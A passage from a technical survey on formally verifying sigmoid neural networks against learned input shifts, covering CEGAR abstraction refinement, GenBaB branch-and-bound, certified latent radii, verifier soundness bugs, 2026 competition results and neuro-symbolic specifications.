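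Both bounds are sound because the sigmoid is at least as steep as the lines between the end points, but they are 0.342 apart. At v = 1 they allow any brightness from 0.434 to 0.776, but the true value is ρ(1) = 0.731. The bounds therefore allow w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.75, which gives a margin of 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.1 = −0.15. This counterexample is spurious because no code produces those two pixels.

The same thing happens in a full-sized generator, which outputs 784 pixels. The generator turns each code into exactly one image, but the abstraction lets every pixel take any value in its own band, independently of its neighbours. It therefore allows some of the static that the learned set was supposed to exclude.

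Splitting at zero makes the description of a ReLU exact, but a sigmoid is still curved on each side of zero. A verifier that abstracts each sigmoid only once therefore cannot make further progress if its first attempt fails. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in the 2021 verification competition, where α,β-CROWN left some sigmoid problems unsolved but never reached the five-minute limit on any sigmoid problem.

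*Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) makes the lines tighter by using tangents and tuning them during the proof. For v between −2 and 2, the tightest possible lines are 0.055 apart in the middle of the range, which is close enough to prove the example. If the classifier's constant were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the label would still never change, but no single pair of straight lines would be tight enough to prove this.

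### The refinement loop

Wu and colleagues use counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an established technique from hardware and software verification. It starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it only where a spurious counterexample shows that it is too loose.

The loop works with a list of conditions. Each neuron has two variables, the input v and the output w of its activation function ρ. The weights give linear equations between the variables, and the activation functions give equations of the form w = ρ(v). The verifier adds the limits on the code and the negation of the requirement, which is that some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If no values of the variables satisfy all these conditions, the requirement holds.

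1. **Abstract.** The program replaces each equation w = ρ(v) with the two linear bounds. The ReLUs stay exact.
2. **Prove.** Marabou looks for an assignment that satisfies the relaxed conditions. If none exists, the loop ends with a proof.
3. **Test.** If Marabou finds an assignment, the program compares w with ρ(v) at every sigmoid. If they all match, the assignment describes something the real network does, and the loop ends with a real counterexample.
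4. **Refine.** Otherwise, the program adds a new bound at some of the sigmoids that don't match, and goes back to step 2.

Other verifiers can replace Marabou if they accept piecewise-linear conditions and return counterexamples. A program that only computes bounds and then returns "unknown" won't work, because step 4 learns from an assignment. The first abstraction is also replaceable. Wu and colleagues ran the loop with PRIMA as well, which bounds groups of activations together and is usually more precise than DeepPoly.

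The test in step 3 can't be applied exactly, because ρ(v) is irrational for every rational v except 0 and a computer's finite decimals can't represent it. An implementation has to accept a small difference. It would also make sense to run the real joined network on the code z from each spurious assignment, since z may still produce a misclassified image even if the assignment's values at the sigmoids are wrong. This check takes almost no compute, but the published algorithm doesn't include it.

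### A bound with two segments

Suppose the verifier returns the point (p, q) at some sigmoid, meaning input p and output q, but q is not ρ(p). The new bound passes through the true point (p, ρ(p)) and bends there:

h(v) = ρ(p) + β(v − p)  for v ≤ p

h(v) = ρ(p) + γ(v − p)  for v > p

If q is below ρ(p), the program adds the condition w ≥ h(v). If q is above ρ(p), it adds w ≤ h(v). In either case, the new condition excludes the false point because h(p) = ρ(p).

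The slopes β and γ must be chosen so that h doesn't cut off any part of the true curve. Wu and colleagues prove a lemma that suitable slopes exist for any S-shaped function and any false point strictly inside the input range. When the point is too low, even a crude choice works. To the right of p, γ can be 0, because the curve never decreases and so stays at or above ρ(p). To the left, β can be the curve's greatest slope, which is 0.25 for the sigmoid. The curve can't fall faster than that as v moves left from p, so it never drops below the line.

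Two segments are necessary. In the example, a straight lower bound that is valid from −2 to 2 can be at most 0.677 at v = 1, so no single line can exclude a false point such as (1, 0.70). The bound h excludes it because h(1) = 0.731.

Wu and colleagues choose tighter slopes than the crude ones, based on where the inflection point lies. Their proof covers five cases for a false point below the curve. Here l and u are the ends of the input range, a tangent line touches the curve at one point, and a secant line passes through two points on it.

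| Inflection point | Segment left of p | Segment right of p |
|---|---|---|
| At or beyond u, so the curve is convex throughout | Tangent at p | The same tangent |
| Between p and u | Tangent at p | A line no steeper than the curve anywhere from p to u |
| At p | Tangent at p | Secant from p to u |
| Between l and p | A line steep enough to stay below the curve | Secant from p to u |
| At or before l, so the curve is concave throughout | Secant from l to p | Secant from p to u |

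The tangents and secants are the best possible slopes for a bound through (p, ρ(p)). The other two entries are not the best possible, and Wu and colleagues note that a search could improve them. The cases for a false point above the curve mirror these.

This recipe is usually tighter than a fixed left slope of 0.25. For example, with an input range from 2 to 4 and p = 3, the secant on the left has a slope of 0.072, so the bound stays much closer to the curve.

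### The loop on the example

In the two-pixel network, the verifier returned v = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.75. Both outputs should have been 0.731, so both sigmoids get a new bound. For the first pixel, which is too dark, the program can add

w₁ ≥ 0.731 + 0.25(v − 1)  for v ≤ 1

w₁ ≥ 0.731 + 0.1497(v − 1)  for v > 1

The left segment is sound because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. The right segment lies just below the secant from v = 1 to v = 2, which is below the curve because the sigmoid is concave there. At v = 1 the bound requires w₁ ≥ 0.731, which excludes w₁ = 0.5.

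For the second pixel, which is too bright, one straight line near the tangent at v = 1 is enough:

w₂ ≤ 0.732 + 0.197(v − 1)

The improvement extends well beyond v = 1. At v = 2 the lower bound on w₁ rises from 0.539 to 0.881, and at v = 0 it rises from 0.329 to 0.481, compared with a true value of 0.5. The verifier keeps both the old and new bounds and applies the stricter one, so nothing changes below about v = −1.05, where the old line is higher.

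The second proof attempt also fails, but narrowly. At v = −1.05, the bounds allow w₁ = 0.219 and w₂ = 0.328, although both are actually 0.259, and the resulting margin is −0.009. The program adds another bound for the first pixel through (−1.05, 0.259), with a slope of 0.192 to the left of that point and 0.105 to the right. Now w₂ can exceed w₁ by at most 0.095, so the margin is at least 0.005 and the third attempt succeeds.

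The published recipe would have been looser at the first refinement, where the inflection point lies between l and p. That case is one of the two entries that aren't optimal. Its soundness proof requires a left slope of at least 0.402, although 0.25 is enough and the best possible value is about 0.236. The recipe's right segment is the same secant as in the example.

### How many bounds to add

Each new bound adds computation to the next proof attempt. The lower bound in the example gets flatter at v = 1, so the region above it is not convex, and linear conditions alone can't describe it. The verifier has to consider v ≤ 1 and v > 1 separately, as it does the two phases of a ReLU. In the worst case, each such bound doubles the number of combinations of cases to check.

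Adding one bound at any sigmoid where the assigned values don't match is enough to remove a spurious assignment. But adding only one bound per round might take hundreds of rounds on a generator with 784 sigmoids, while adding one at every mismatch could overload the verifier in the first round.

Wu and colleagues compromise by capping the number of bounds added in each refinement and raising the cap each round. The first refinement adds at most m = 30 bounds, and the cap is then multiplied by k = 2 each round, so the next three caps are 60, 120 and 240. By the fifth refinement the total could reach 930, more than one for every MNIST pixel. Robey writes the cap in round i as m × kⁱ. The pair m = 30, k = 2 did best in their tests, but the best values varied between problems. The algorithm goes through the sigmoids in a fixed order and stops at the cap, so it doesn't start with the largest errors.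 Ranking the sigmoids by error first might save some rounds.

Wu and colleagues also tried describing every sigmoid precisely from the start, with two or three linear pieces per bound, but this certified smaller changes than the loop did. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) reports that up to five linear pieces approximate a sigmoid or tanh well. However, 784 sigmoids with five pieces each have 5⁷⁸⁴ combinations, and most of the detail is irrelevant to any one proof.

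Marabou searches these combinations selectively. The current version, described in *Marabou 2.0*, measures how far an assignment is from satisfying the piecewise-linear conditions and adjusts it to reduce the total violation. If it can't reduce the violation to zero, it splits on the condition that most influences the total. The new bounds are also piecewise-linear conditions, so Marabou handles them in this search the same way it handles the ReLUs.

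Other verifiers could use the bounds too. Wu and colleagues show that h is equivalent to some linear operations combined with a LeakyReLU, an activation function with one slope for negative inputs and another for positive ones. The refined abstraction can therefore be written as an ordinary piecewise-linear network. Wu and colleagues did not use this, but it would let verifiers that run on graphics cards carry out step 2.

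### What the loop guarantees

If the loop reports a proof, the requirement holds for the real joined network. The initial linear bounds contain the whole sigmoid curve, so the abstraction allows every assignment the real network can produce. Each new bound removes only points that are not on the curve, so by induction this is still true after any number of rounds. If no allowed assignment breaks the requirement, no code in the set does either.

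The loop also makes progress because the same spurious assignment can never return, although a slightly different one can appear. Refinement keeps shrinking the gaps between the lower bound and the curve but never closes them completely. In the example, the original lower line was 0.331 below the curve at v = 1.5, and the first refinement reduces that gap to 0.012. If the verifier then finds a spurious point at v = 1.5 and refines again, a gap of 0.003 remains at v = 1.75.

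Wu and colleagues prove that the loop is sound, but not that it always ends. When the smallest true margin is well above zero, the remaining gaps should eventually become too small to matter. When it is close to zero, the loop can run for a very long time, so in practice a time limit may end it first.

Complete verification is possible in principle. Wu and colleagues cite a result that verification is decidable for networks with a single layer of sigmoids, which is the form their joined networks have, but they say the procedure takes too much computation to use.

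### Soundness on paper and in software

The proof of soundness assumes exact arithmetic, and even a small rounding error can make a bound unsound. In the example, the secant from v = 1 to v = 2 has a slope of 0.14974. Rounding it to 0.150 would put the lower bound at 0.881 when v = 2, slightly above the true value of 0.8808. The bound would then exclude a real output, and the verifier could certify a false requirement. To remain sound, an implementation has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

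At least one published result of the method appears to be wrong. On a benchmark with ordinary norm balls, Wu and colleagues reported certificates for 96 of 100 images on a nine-layer sigmoid network. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* reports that at most 92 can be robust, because an attack finds counterexamples for the others. If both papers used the same images, at least four certificates are false. The cause isn't known. The error doesn't affect the proof of the lemma, but it weakens confidence in the software behind the other results.

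Such errors are hard to notice when no attack succeeds. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 networks, with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations, to contain a total of 206 known counterexamples that attacks usually miss. A verifier that certifies one of these cases must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers. Zhou and colleagues also note that Marabou once certified every problem in a competition benchmark because of a fault in how it used an external solver.

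One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Marabou can do this, but only with some of its features.

### GenBaB: splitting the range instead

In 2024, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduced GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to curved activations. For a sigmoid, GenBaB splits the input range in two and bounds the function with new straight lines on each part.

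In the two-pixel example, splitting at v = 0 gives the ranges −2 to 0 and 0 to 2. The curve bends in only one direction in each half, so straight lines fit it much better. The tightest lines are at most 0.041 apart, compared with 0.342 for DeepPoly's lines over the whole range. Both halves pass, even if the classifier's constant is 0.05. One split helps both pixels because they share the input v. In a real generator, each pixel has its own input, and the verifier has to choose which inputs to split.

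The first of the two decisions GenBaB makes at every step is where to split. A ReLU is always split at zero, but the best point for a curve depends on its input range. GenBaB picks the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on both sides of the split. It does this in advance for a grid of ranges and stores the results in a lookup table. Building the table for a sigmoid network took 49 seconds, and the same table works for every image.

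The second decision is which neuron to split. Computing the new bound on the margin for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. During the first proof attempt, it saves linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's inputs. To evaluate a candidate, it recomputes the lines only for the activations that take the split neuron as input, then uses the saved bounds to go directly back to the network's inputs. An older method drops part of the calculation at this point, which makes its estimates less accurate.

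For sigmoids, choosing which neuron to split mattered far more than choosing where to split it. The GenBaB experiments included 100 CIFAR-10 problems on a four-layer sigmoid network, chosen because basic linear bounds couldn't solve them. Branch and bound solved 34 with the older neuron selection method and midpoint splits. The new selection method raised this to 57, and the lookup table of split points added one more. The table helped more on GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, raising the number solved from 74 to 82.

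Like GenBaB, Marabou may split the sigmoid's range when it handles a two-segment bound, at the point p where the bound bends. The two methods differ mainly in how they choose the split. CEGAR gets both the neuron and the point from a specific false assignment, so it needs a solver that can produce one. GenBaB uses only bounds, which lets it process many parts of the problem at once on a graphics card. GenBaB also keeps a list of unproved parts and continues from them, while the CEGAR loop reruns its verifier on the whole refined problem in every round.

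Wu and colleagues say that all earlier verifiers for S-shaped activations were limited to a single abstraction. However, the GenBaB paper lists VeriNet, a verifier from 2020, among the tools that could already branch on sigmoids. GenBaB's published tests mainly use norm balls, with one application to power grids. Its design does not rule out a joined network, since it accepts any mixture of ReLUs and sigmoids.

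### Later methods

Most later work has followed the splitting approach. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies it to networks that process sequences. When the first bounds are too loose, the method picks an important neuron whose input range includes zero, splits the range there and recomputes the bounds from that neuron's step onwards. Always splitting at zero is simpler than using GenBaB's lookup table, and it suits sigmoid and tanh because zero is their inflection point.

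*Closing the Loop* (2026) verifies physical systems controlled by neural networks. It divides a function's domain into smaller boxes and bounds the function separately on each. The result is never looser than a single bound over the whole domain.

Dividing the input domain could also work for a joined network, because all 784 pixels depend on the same eight numbers. A smaller box of codes narrows the input range of many sigmoids at once, whereas GenBaB narrows one neuron at a time. Eight dimensions are still a lot for this method, since cutting every range in half gives 256 boxes and cutting every range into ten parts gives 100 million.

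The 2024 version of Marabou still includes CEGAR as a solving mode for sigmoid and tanh, and its developers say they could extend it to other activations. Marabou came second to α,β-CROWN in the 2023 verification competition but isn't among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. α,β-CROWN uses GenBaB for curved activations.

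## How large a learned shift has been certified

Wu and colleagues certified an average maximum latent radius δ of 0.157 for sheared MNIST digits and 0.287 for foggy CIFAR-10 photographs on the smallest networks they tested. A radius of 1 is one standard deviation of the generator's code, so these certificates cover only slight variations on a typical change.

### Searching for the largest radius

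Wu and colleagues trained a separate CVAE for each shift, each with a code of eight numbers. They searched for the largest certifiable radius for shear, which slants an MNIST digit sideways, and for fog on CIFAR-10. They used two generators for each shift, pairing them with three classifiers for shear and two for fog.

All the classifiers are tiny. The MNIST classifiers have two hidden layers, with 32 neurons each in the smallest and 128 and 64 in the largest. The CIFAR-10 classifiers have two convolutional layers of three filters each and a hidden layer of 25 neurons. By comparison, the first layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 64 filters. Wu and colleagues list the classifiers' small size as a limitation and attribute it to the limited capacity of the verifiers that their refinement loop calls.

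For each pair of networks, they took the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly. Starting from δ = 0, they raised the radius in steps of 0.02 and gave the verifier up to 20 minutes at each step. They compared three configurations:

- **Bounds alone.** DeepPoly's linear bounds, with no search.
- **Bounds with search.** Marabou handles the ReLUs exactly by splitting on their phases, but each sigmoid keeps its original pair of lines.
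- **CEGAR.** The same search, with new bounds on the sigmoids wherever a spurious counterexample calls for them.

The table gives the average largest radius for the smallest and largest pair on each dataset, with the average running time at that radius.

| Shift and networks | Bounds alone | Bounds with search | CEGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST shear, smallest pair | 0.104 | 0.139 (7.8 s) | 0.157 (84.1 s) |
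| MNIST shear, largest pair | 0.082 | 0.116 (75.7 s) | 0.122 (163.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10 fog, smallest pair | 0.219 | 0.273 (33.5 s) | 0.287 (140.8 s) |
| CIFAR-10 fog, largest pair | 0.120 | 0.154 (7.9 s) | 0.172 (140.2 s) |

CEGAR certified the largest average radius for all ten pairs, but most of the improvement came from the search over ReLU phases. Adding that search to the bounds raised the radius by 25% to 41%. Refining the sigmoids raised it by roughly another 5% to 13%, an average gain that was always less than one step of 0.02. On the largest MNIST pair, the loop averaged 0.6 rounds per image at the final radius, so many images needed no refinement.

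Classifier size made little difference. With the smaller MNIST generator, the radius fell only from 0.157 to 0.146 as the classifier grew from 64 to 192 hidden neurons. The radius was also lower with the larger generator, but that comparison is less informative because the same δ can allow different amounts of change in different generators.

The number of bounds added per round also affected the results. Wu and colleagues tried six settings on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 problems. Only the setting they adopted, a cap of 30 bounds that doubles each round, solved all 20. A cap of 50 that grew by half each round solved seven of the ten MNIST problems. The test may favour the adopted setting, because each problem used the largest radius already proved for that image, probably with the same setting.

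### Refining every sigmoid from the start

In tests by Wu and colleagues, describing every sigmoid in detail from the start did worse than CEGAR on all six MNIST pairs.

On the smallest pair, the average radius was 0.137 with either two or three line segments per bound, compared with 0.139 for the ordinary search with one line per bound and 0.157 for CEGAR. Bounds with multiple segments did worse than the ordinary search on five of the six pairs, and adding a third segment helped on only one pair.

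### Gains on norm balls

Wu and colleagues also ran the loop on ordinary norm-ball problems, starting from the tighter bounds of PRIMA. On four sigmoid networks, with 100 images per network and a limit of 30 minutes, refinement raised the number of certificates from 52 to 65, 57 to 96, 65 to 75 and 56 to 63, respectively.

The jump from 57 to 96 is the disputed result on the nine-layer network. Later attacks suggest that at most 92 images can be robust. Even 92 would be a large gain, but the result is weak evidence for the method until someone explains the discrepancy.

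The gain was much smaller against the best competing verifier. Wu and colleagues took 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition, ran α,β-CROWN first, and then used PRIMA with refinement only on the unsolved problems. α,β-CROWN alone proved 29, and the combination proved 30.

### Large differences between shifts

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 and counted how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify within 20 minutes. They used the larger generators and the largest classifiers, all with ordinary training.

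| Dataset and shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

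On MNIST, most certificates still hold at δ = 0.5 for shifts in brightness, contrast and blur, which leave the strokes in place, but almost none hold for scale, rotation and shear, which move them. A fully connected classifier has separate weights for each pixel, so moving a stroke changes its inputs far more than dimming the stroke does.

The counts don't separate images with a counterexample from images on which the verifier ran out of time. For shear at δ = 0.5, however, the average running time was 136 seconds. If that average includes all 100 queries, at most 11 can have reached the 20-minute limit. The verifier must then have found counterexamples for most of the images it didn't certify, so those failures were due to the classifier rather than the time limit.

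The fog counts don't quite agree with the earlier search, which used the same architectures. With 11 images certified at 0.5, another 53 at 0.2 and another 20 at 0.1, the average largest radius must be at least 0.181, but the search gave 0.172. Wu and colleagues may have retrained the networks in between.

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such counts to find the shifts a network handles badly and retrain it. This works best when the differences are as large as these, because shear and blur have different generators, and δ = 0.2 may not represent an equally severe change in both.

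### What the radii cover

One way to judge a radius is by the probability that a randomly drawn code falls within it. The code's eight numbers follow independent standard normal distributions, so this probability depends only on δ and the shape of the set.

Wu and colleagues write the limit as ‖z‖ ≤ δ without naming the norm. Their experiments very likely used a box, because their algorithm can't handle a Euclidean ball and the competition version of their shear problems also suggests a box. The competition problems are available in VNN-LIB 1.0, a file format that can't express even linear conditions combining several inputs, so the set in that version must be a box or built from boxes, although Ladner and colleagues reproduce a description of the set as a ball.

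For a box with δ = 0.5, each of the code's eight numbers has a 38.3% chance of lying between −0.5 and 0.5. The chance that all eight do is 0.383⁸, or about 1 in 2,200. For a Euclidean ball, the squared length of the code follows a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom, which gives much smaller probabilities.

| δ | Share of codes in a box | Share of codes in a Euclidean ball |
|---|---|---|
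| 0.1 | 1 in 620 million | 1 in 39 billion |
| 0.157 (average for shear) | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 0.287 (average for fog) | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 109,000 |

To contain half of all codes, the box would need δ = 1.7 and the ball δ = 2.7.

These shares may understate how much of the shift a certificate covers. Shear has only one parameter, so the generator's output may depend mostly on one or two of the code's eight numbers. If only one number mattered, a box with δ = 0.157 would cover 12% of the generated changes, and one with δ = 0.5 would cover 38%. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the eight numbers have a visible effect. Unlike Wong and Kolter, they also don't fit a radius to held-out pairs, so the share of actual sheared or foggy test images inside the certified sets is unknown.

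The location of the set matters as much as its size. The code z = 0 produces a typical changed image, not the clean one. Wu and colleagues drew the shear strength for each training example at random between 0.2 and 1.0, so the generator was never trained to produce an unsheared digit. Its central output is probably a digit with a medium slant. A certificate at a small δ covers that digit and others slanted slightly more or less, but not necessarily the clean digit or a barely slanted one. A norm ball, by contrast, always includes the clean image, and a smaller radius always means a milder change.

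The experiments include only images whose clean version the classifier labels correctly, but it may still mislabel the typical changed version. If it does, no radius can be certified, however small. This may be why 24 of the 100 sheared digits got no certificate at δ = 0.1.

Software produced all the shifts, despite the words "real-world" in the paper's title. Wu and colleagues adapted code from the same public collection of corruptions that Wong and Kolter used for CIFAR-10, and varied one strength parameter for each shift. Semantify-NN or DeepG can already verify several of these changes, such as rotation and brightness, directly from formulas, with results in degrees or units of brightness. The experiments are therefore a good test of the verification method, but they provide little evidence about certification against actual weather.

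### Training against the learned shift

Wu and colleagues also asked whether a different training method would make a classifier easier to certify. They compared four on MNIST shear:

- **ERM**, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training data.
- **IRM**, invariant risk minimization, looks for features that predict the label in the same way across several training environments.
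- **PGD**, projected gradient descent, is adversarial training against pixel noise. Here each pixel could change by up to 0.3.
- **MDA**, model-based data augmentation, trains on images from a learned model of the shift.

The second column of numbers below gives accuracy on images from the shear generator. The last two columns give the share of 500 correctly classified test images that the verifier certified.

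| Training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, generated images | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| PGD | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| MDA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Training on the learned shift worked best and barely reduced clean accuracy. Some of this advantage is expected, as it was in Wong and Kolter's experiments, because the classifier trained on the kind of generated image that the verifier checked. MDA also trained at a latent radius of 1.0, ten times the larger of the two certified radii. Even so, 13.4% of its images got no certificate at δ = 0.1.

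The networks trained with IRM and PGD have accuracies on generated images within one percentage point of each other, and their certified rates at δ = 0.05 are just as close. At δ = 0.1, the certified rate for IRM is half that for PGD. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a shift is a poor substitute for verification. That seems right, although the certified rate also depends on how easy a network is to verify. The IRM network may be robust on some images where the verifier could not prove it within the time limit.

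At δ = 0.05, each of the four classifiers has a certified rate higher than its accuracy on generated images. This would be very unlikely if the certificates covered most of the shift, since proving that a classifier is correct on the whole set is harder than classifying one random member correctly. The certified sets are so small that they leave out most of the images the classifiers get wrong.

The requirement was also weaker in this experiment. Wu and colleagues verified "targeted" robustness, which normally means that the classifier never switches to one chosen wrong label, though it may switch to others. Despite the weaker requirement, ordinary training did worse here than in the table of shifts, with 62.4% certified at δ = 0.1 compared with 76 of 100 for the same architecture. The larger sample or a separate training run could explain the difference.

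### Snow and rain on traffic signs

More recent work has tested training with learned shifts but has not certified the results. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on clear images from CURE-TSR, the traffic-sign dataset that Robey and colleagues used, and tested them in snow and rain at five levels of severity. They used the MUNIT generator from Robey and colleagues' work and compared three ways of choosing its code during training: one random draw, the worst of ten random draws, and ten steps of gradient search for a code that causes errors.

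Martínez-Martínez and colleagues use "model-based data augmentation" (MDA) only for the single random draw and call the gradient search "model-based adversarial training". Wu and colleagues call their method MDA but used ten gradient steps, so their best result belongs under model-based adversarial training.

In the heaviest snow, all three ways of choosing codes gave about 76% accuracy. Accuracy was below 70% with ordinary training and with adversarial training on pixel noise, and about 55% with AugMix, which mixes hand-written image effects. The classifiers trained on generated snow were also less overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 20 percentage points, compared with over 30 for the others.

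Rain was harder, and the results depended on the severity used in training:

| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| Adversarial, pixel noise | 54.0% |
| Ordinary | 57.9% |
| Random generated rain, level 5 | 59.2% |
| Gradient search, level 5 | 62.8% |
| Random generated rain, level 2 | 66.1% |
| Gradient search, level 2 | 70.2% |

Training on random rain at level 5 beat ordinary training by only 1.3 points. Milder generated rain helped more, even though the test used the heaviest real level in the dataset. This may be because very heavy generated rain hides the sign, so the classifier learns little from it. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues infer that the best training severity depends on the type of weather.

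The gradient search takes about ten times as much computation as a random draw, and it isn't clearly better. In the heaviest snow and rain, the two methods differed significantly in only one of four comparisons, accuracy in rain. The search may still be worthwhile for certification, because a verifier has to account for the worst code in the set. The snow-and-rain study doesn't show whether it is, because it tested the classifiers on the dataset's own images, not on the worst codes.

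### What verifiers can do in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since these experiments. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. As in 2025, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics cards. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

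Network size alone no longer prevents certification. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and settled 160 of 200 on residual networks about as deep as ResNet-18. But the input changes in such problems are often very small. One benchmark simulates camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Difficult problems also remain on networks trained to be certifiable. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 on a new benchmark of such problems.

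A proof can earn points in the competition even if no one can confirm that it is correct. On 200 problems with small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 123, while a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. All of ACT's answers earned points because no tool found a counterexample. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the main track, so its perfect score here is hard to trust.

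Problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) build networks whose robustness follows from a short mathematical argument. One construction puts this function in front of a network for each input x:

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

When x lies between α and β, both ReLUs are zero and the function returns the constant t. If the whole perturbation set lies in that range, the later layers always receive the same input and give the same output, however large the rest of the network is. A verifier that does not detect this may have difficulty certifying a network that is trivially robust.

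Another construction uses two ReLUs that share an input s. If b > c, then ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, with b = 0.5 and c = 0. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets ranges of [0, 1.5] and [0, 1], so it allows a difference as low as −1. The two-pixel joined network had the same problem.

Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers on problems in which every requirement is true. The test shows which requirements a verifier fails to prove, and any violation a verifier reports is an error. They found several faults in the handling of numerical tolerances and one programming error. Their test complements SoundnessBench, which uses hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. The problems in their test use norm balls, not learned sets.

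The competition also directly reran learned-shift verification, using 72 MNIST shear problems contributed by the Marabou team. Each problem joined a generator to a classifier, and the average time limit was five minutes. Six tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 72, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without search, settled 61. ACT gave seven incorrect or unsupported answers.

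Tools can now routinely answer learned-shift queries that were once a research problem for networks of this size, but the networks have hardly grown. Ladner and colleagues list the joined networks at 342,000 to 855,000 weights, and the smallest pair from the original experiments has about 343,000. They don't give the radii, so we can't tell whether the tools can certify a larger share of the shift. The competition's much larger joined networks, with up to 68 million weights, come from a benchmark about the distance to a car in a generated image. The best tools settled 20 of that benchmark's 21 problems.

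## Output requirements beyond a fixed label

Most of the certificates so far require a classifier to keep one known label on every image in a set. Many useful requirements don't fit this form. "The car brakes when a stop sign appears" applies to images that nobody has labelled, and "the aircraft stays on the runway" concerns a long series of steering commands, any of which could be slightly off without doing harm. Researchers have handled both much as they handle a learned perturbation set, by connecting additional networks to the one under test and verifying them all together.

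### Networks inside the requirement

No formula over pixels describes every stop sign, since signs can be tilted, faded or half hidden. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the missing formula with a second network, which they call a specification network. The result is a neural-symbolic specification, a logical requirement in which some of the terms are themselves neural networks. Their Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL) writes such a requirement as a precondition, a list of network runs and a postcondition:

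{condition on the inputs}  y₁ ← f(x₁), y₂ ← g(x₂), …  {condition on inputs and outputs}

For the stop sign, f is a driving network that chooses between left, right, accelerate and decelerate, and g is a detector that answers yes or no:

{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁), y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The precondition makes both networks read the same image.

A specification network can also keep the verifier away from meaningless inputs. An autoencoder usually reproduces images like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a small reconstruction error suggests that an input is realistic. If g is an autoencoder and f is a classifier, one can require f to be confident whenever it gives label c to a realistic input:

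{true}  y₁ ← f(x), y₂ ← g(x)  {d(x, y₂) ≤ ε and argmax(y₁) = c → confidence > δ}

Here d is the largest difference in any pixel. Xie and colleagues define confidence as the score for c minus a penalty, which is the sum of the other labels' scores divided by the total number of labels. If there are ten labels, c scores 12 and the other scores add up to 30, the confidence is 12 − 3 = 9. If c instead ties with another label at 12 and the other eight score 0, the confidence is 10.8, even though the classifier can't separate the two leading labels.

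DFV restricts the search to realistic inputs by generating them from a short code. The autoencoder only filters inputs, so the verifier has to search over every pixel. The advantage of filtering is that the set includes images the autoencoder reproduces only approximately, as long as the error is at most ε.

NESAL can also apply the same network to two inputs. Fairness, for example, can require f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ describe two people who differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex.

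### One query for all the networks

To check a NESAL requirement, the verifier lists the conditions for every neuron, as Wu and colleagues do for a joined network, but combines the conditions for all the networks in one list. It then adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, and searches for values that satisfy the whole list.

Suppose the image is a single number x between 0 and 1. The detector outputs a score of x − 0.6, where a positive score means yes, and the controller brakes with strength ReLU(2x − 1). The requirement is a braking strength of at least 0.2 whenever the score is positive. A violation would need x > 0.6 and 2x − 1 < 0.2, but the second condition means x < 0.6, so the requirement holds. If the required strength were 0.3, x = 0.62 would be a counterexample, because the score would be 0.02 and the braking strength 0.24.

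A solver for ReLU networks works the same way regardless of which network each condition came from, so Xie and colleagues could build their tool on Marabou without substantially changing its core. They extended its input language, tracked which variables belonged to which network, and changed how it reports counterexamples.

### Experiments with digits and traffic signs

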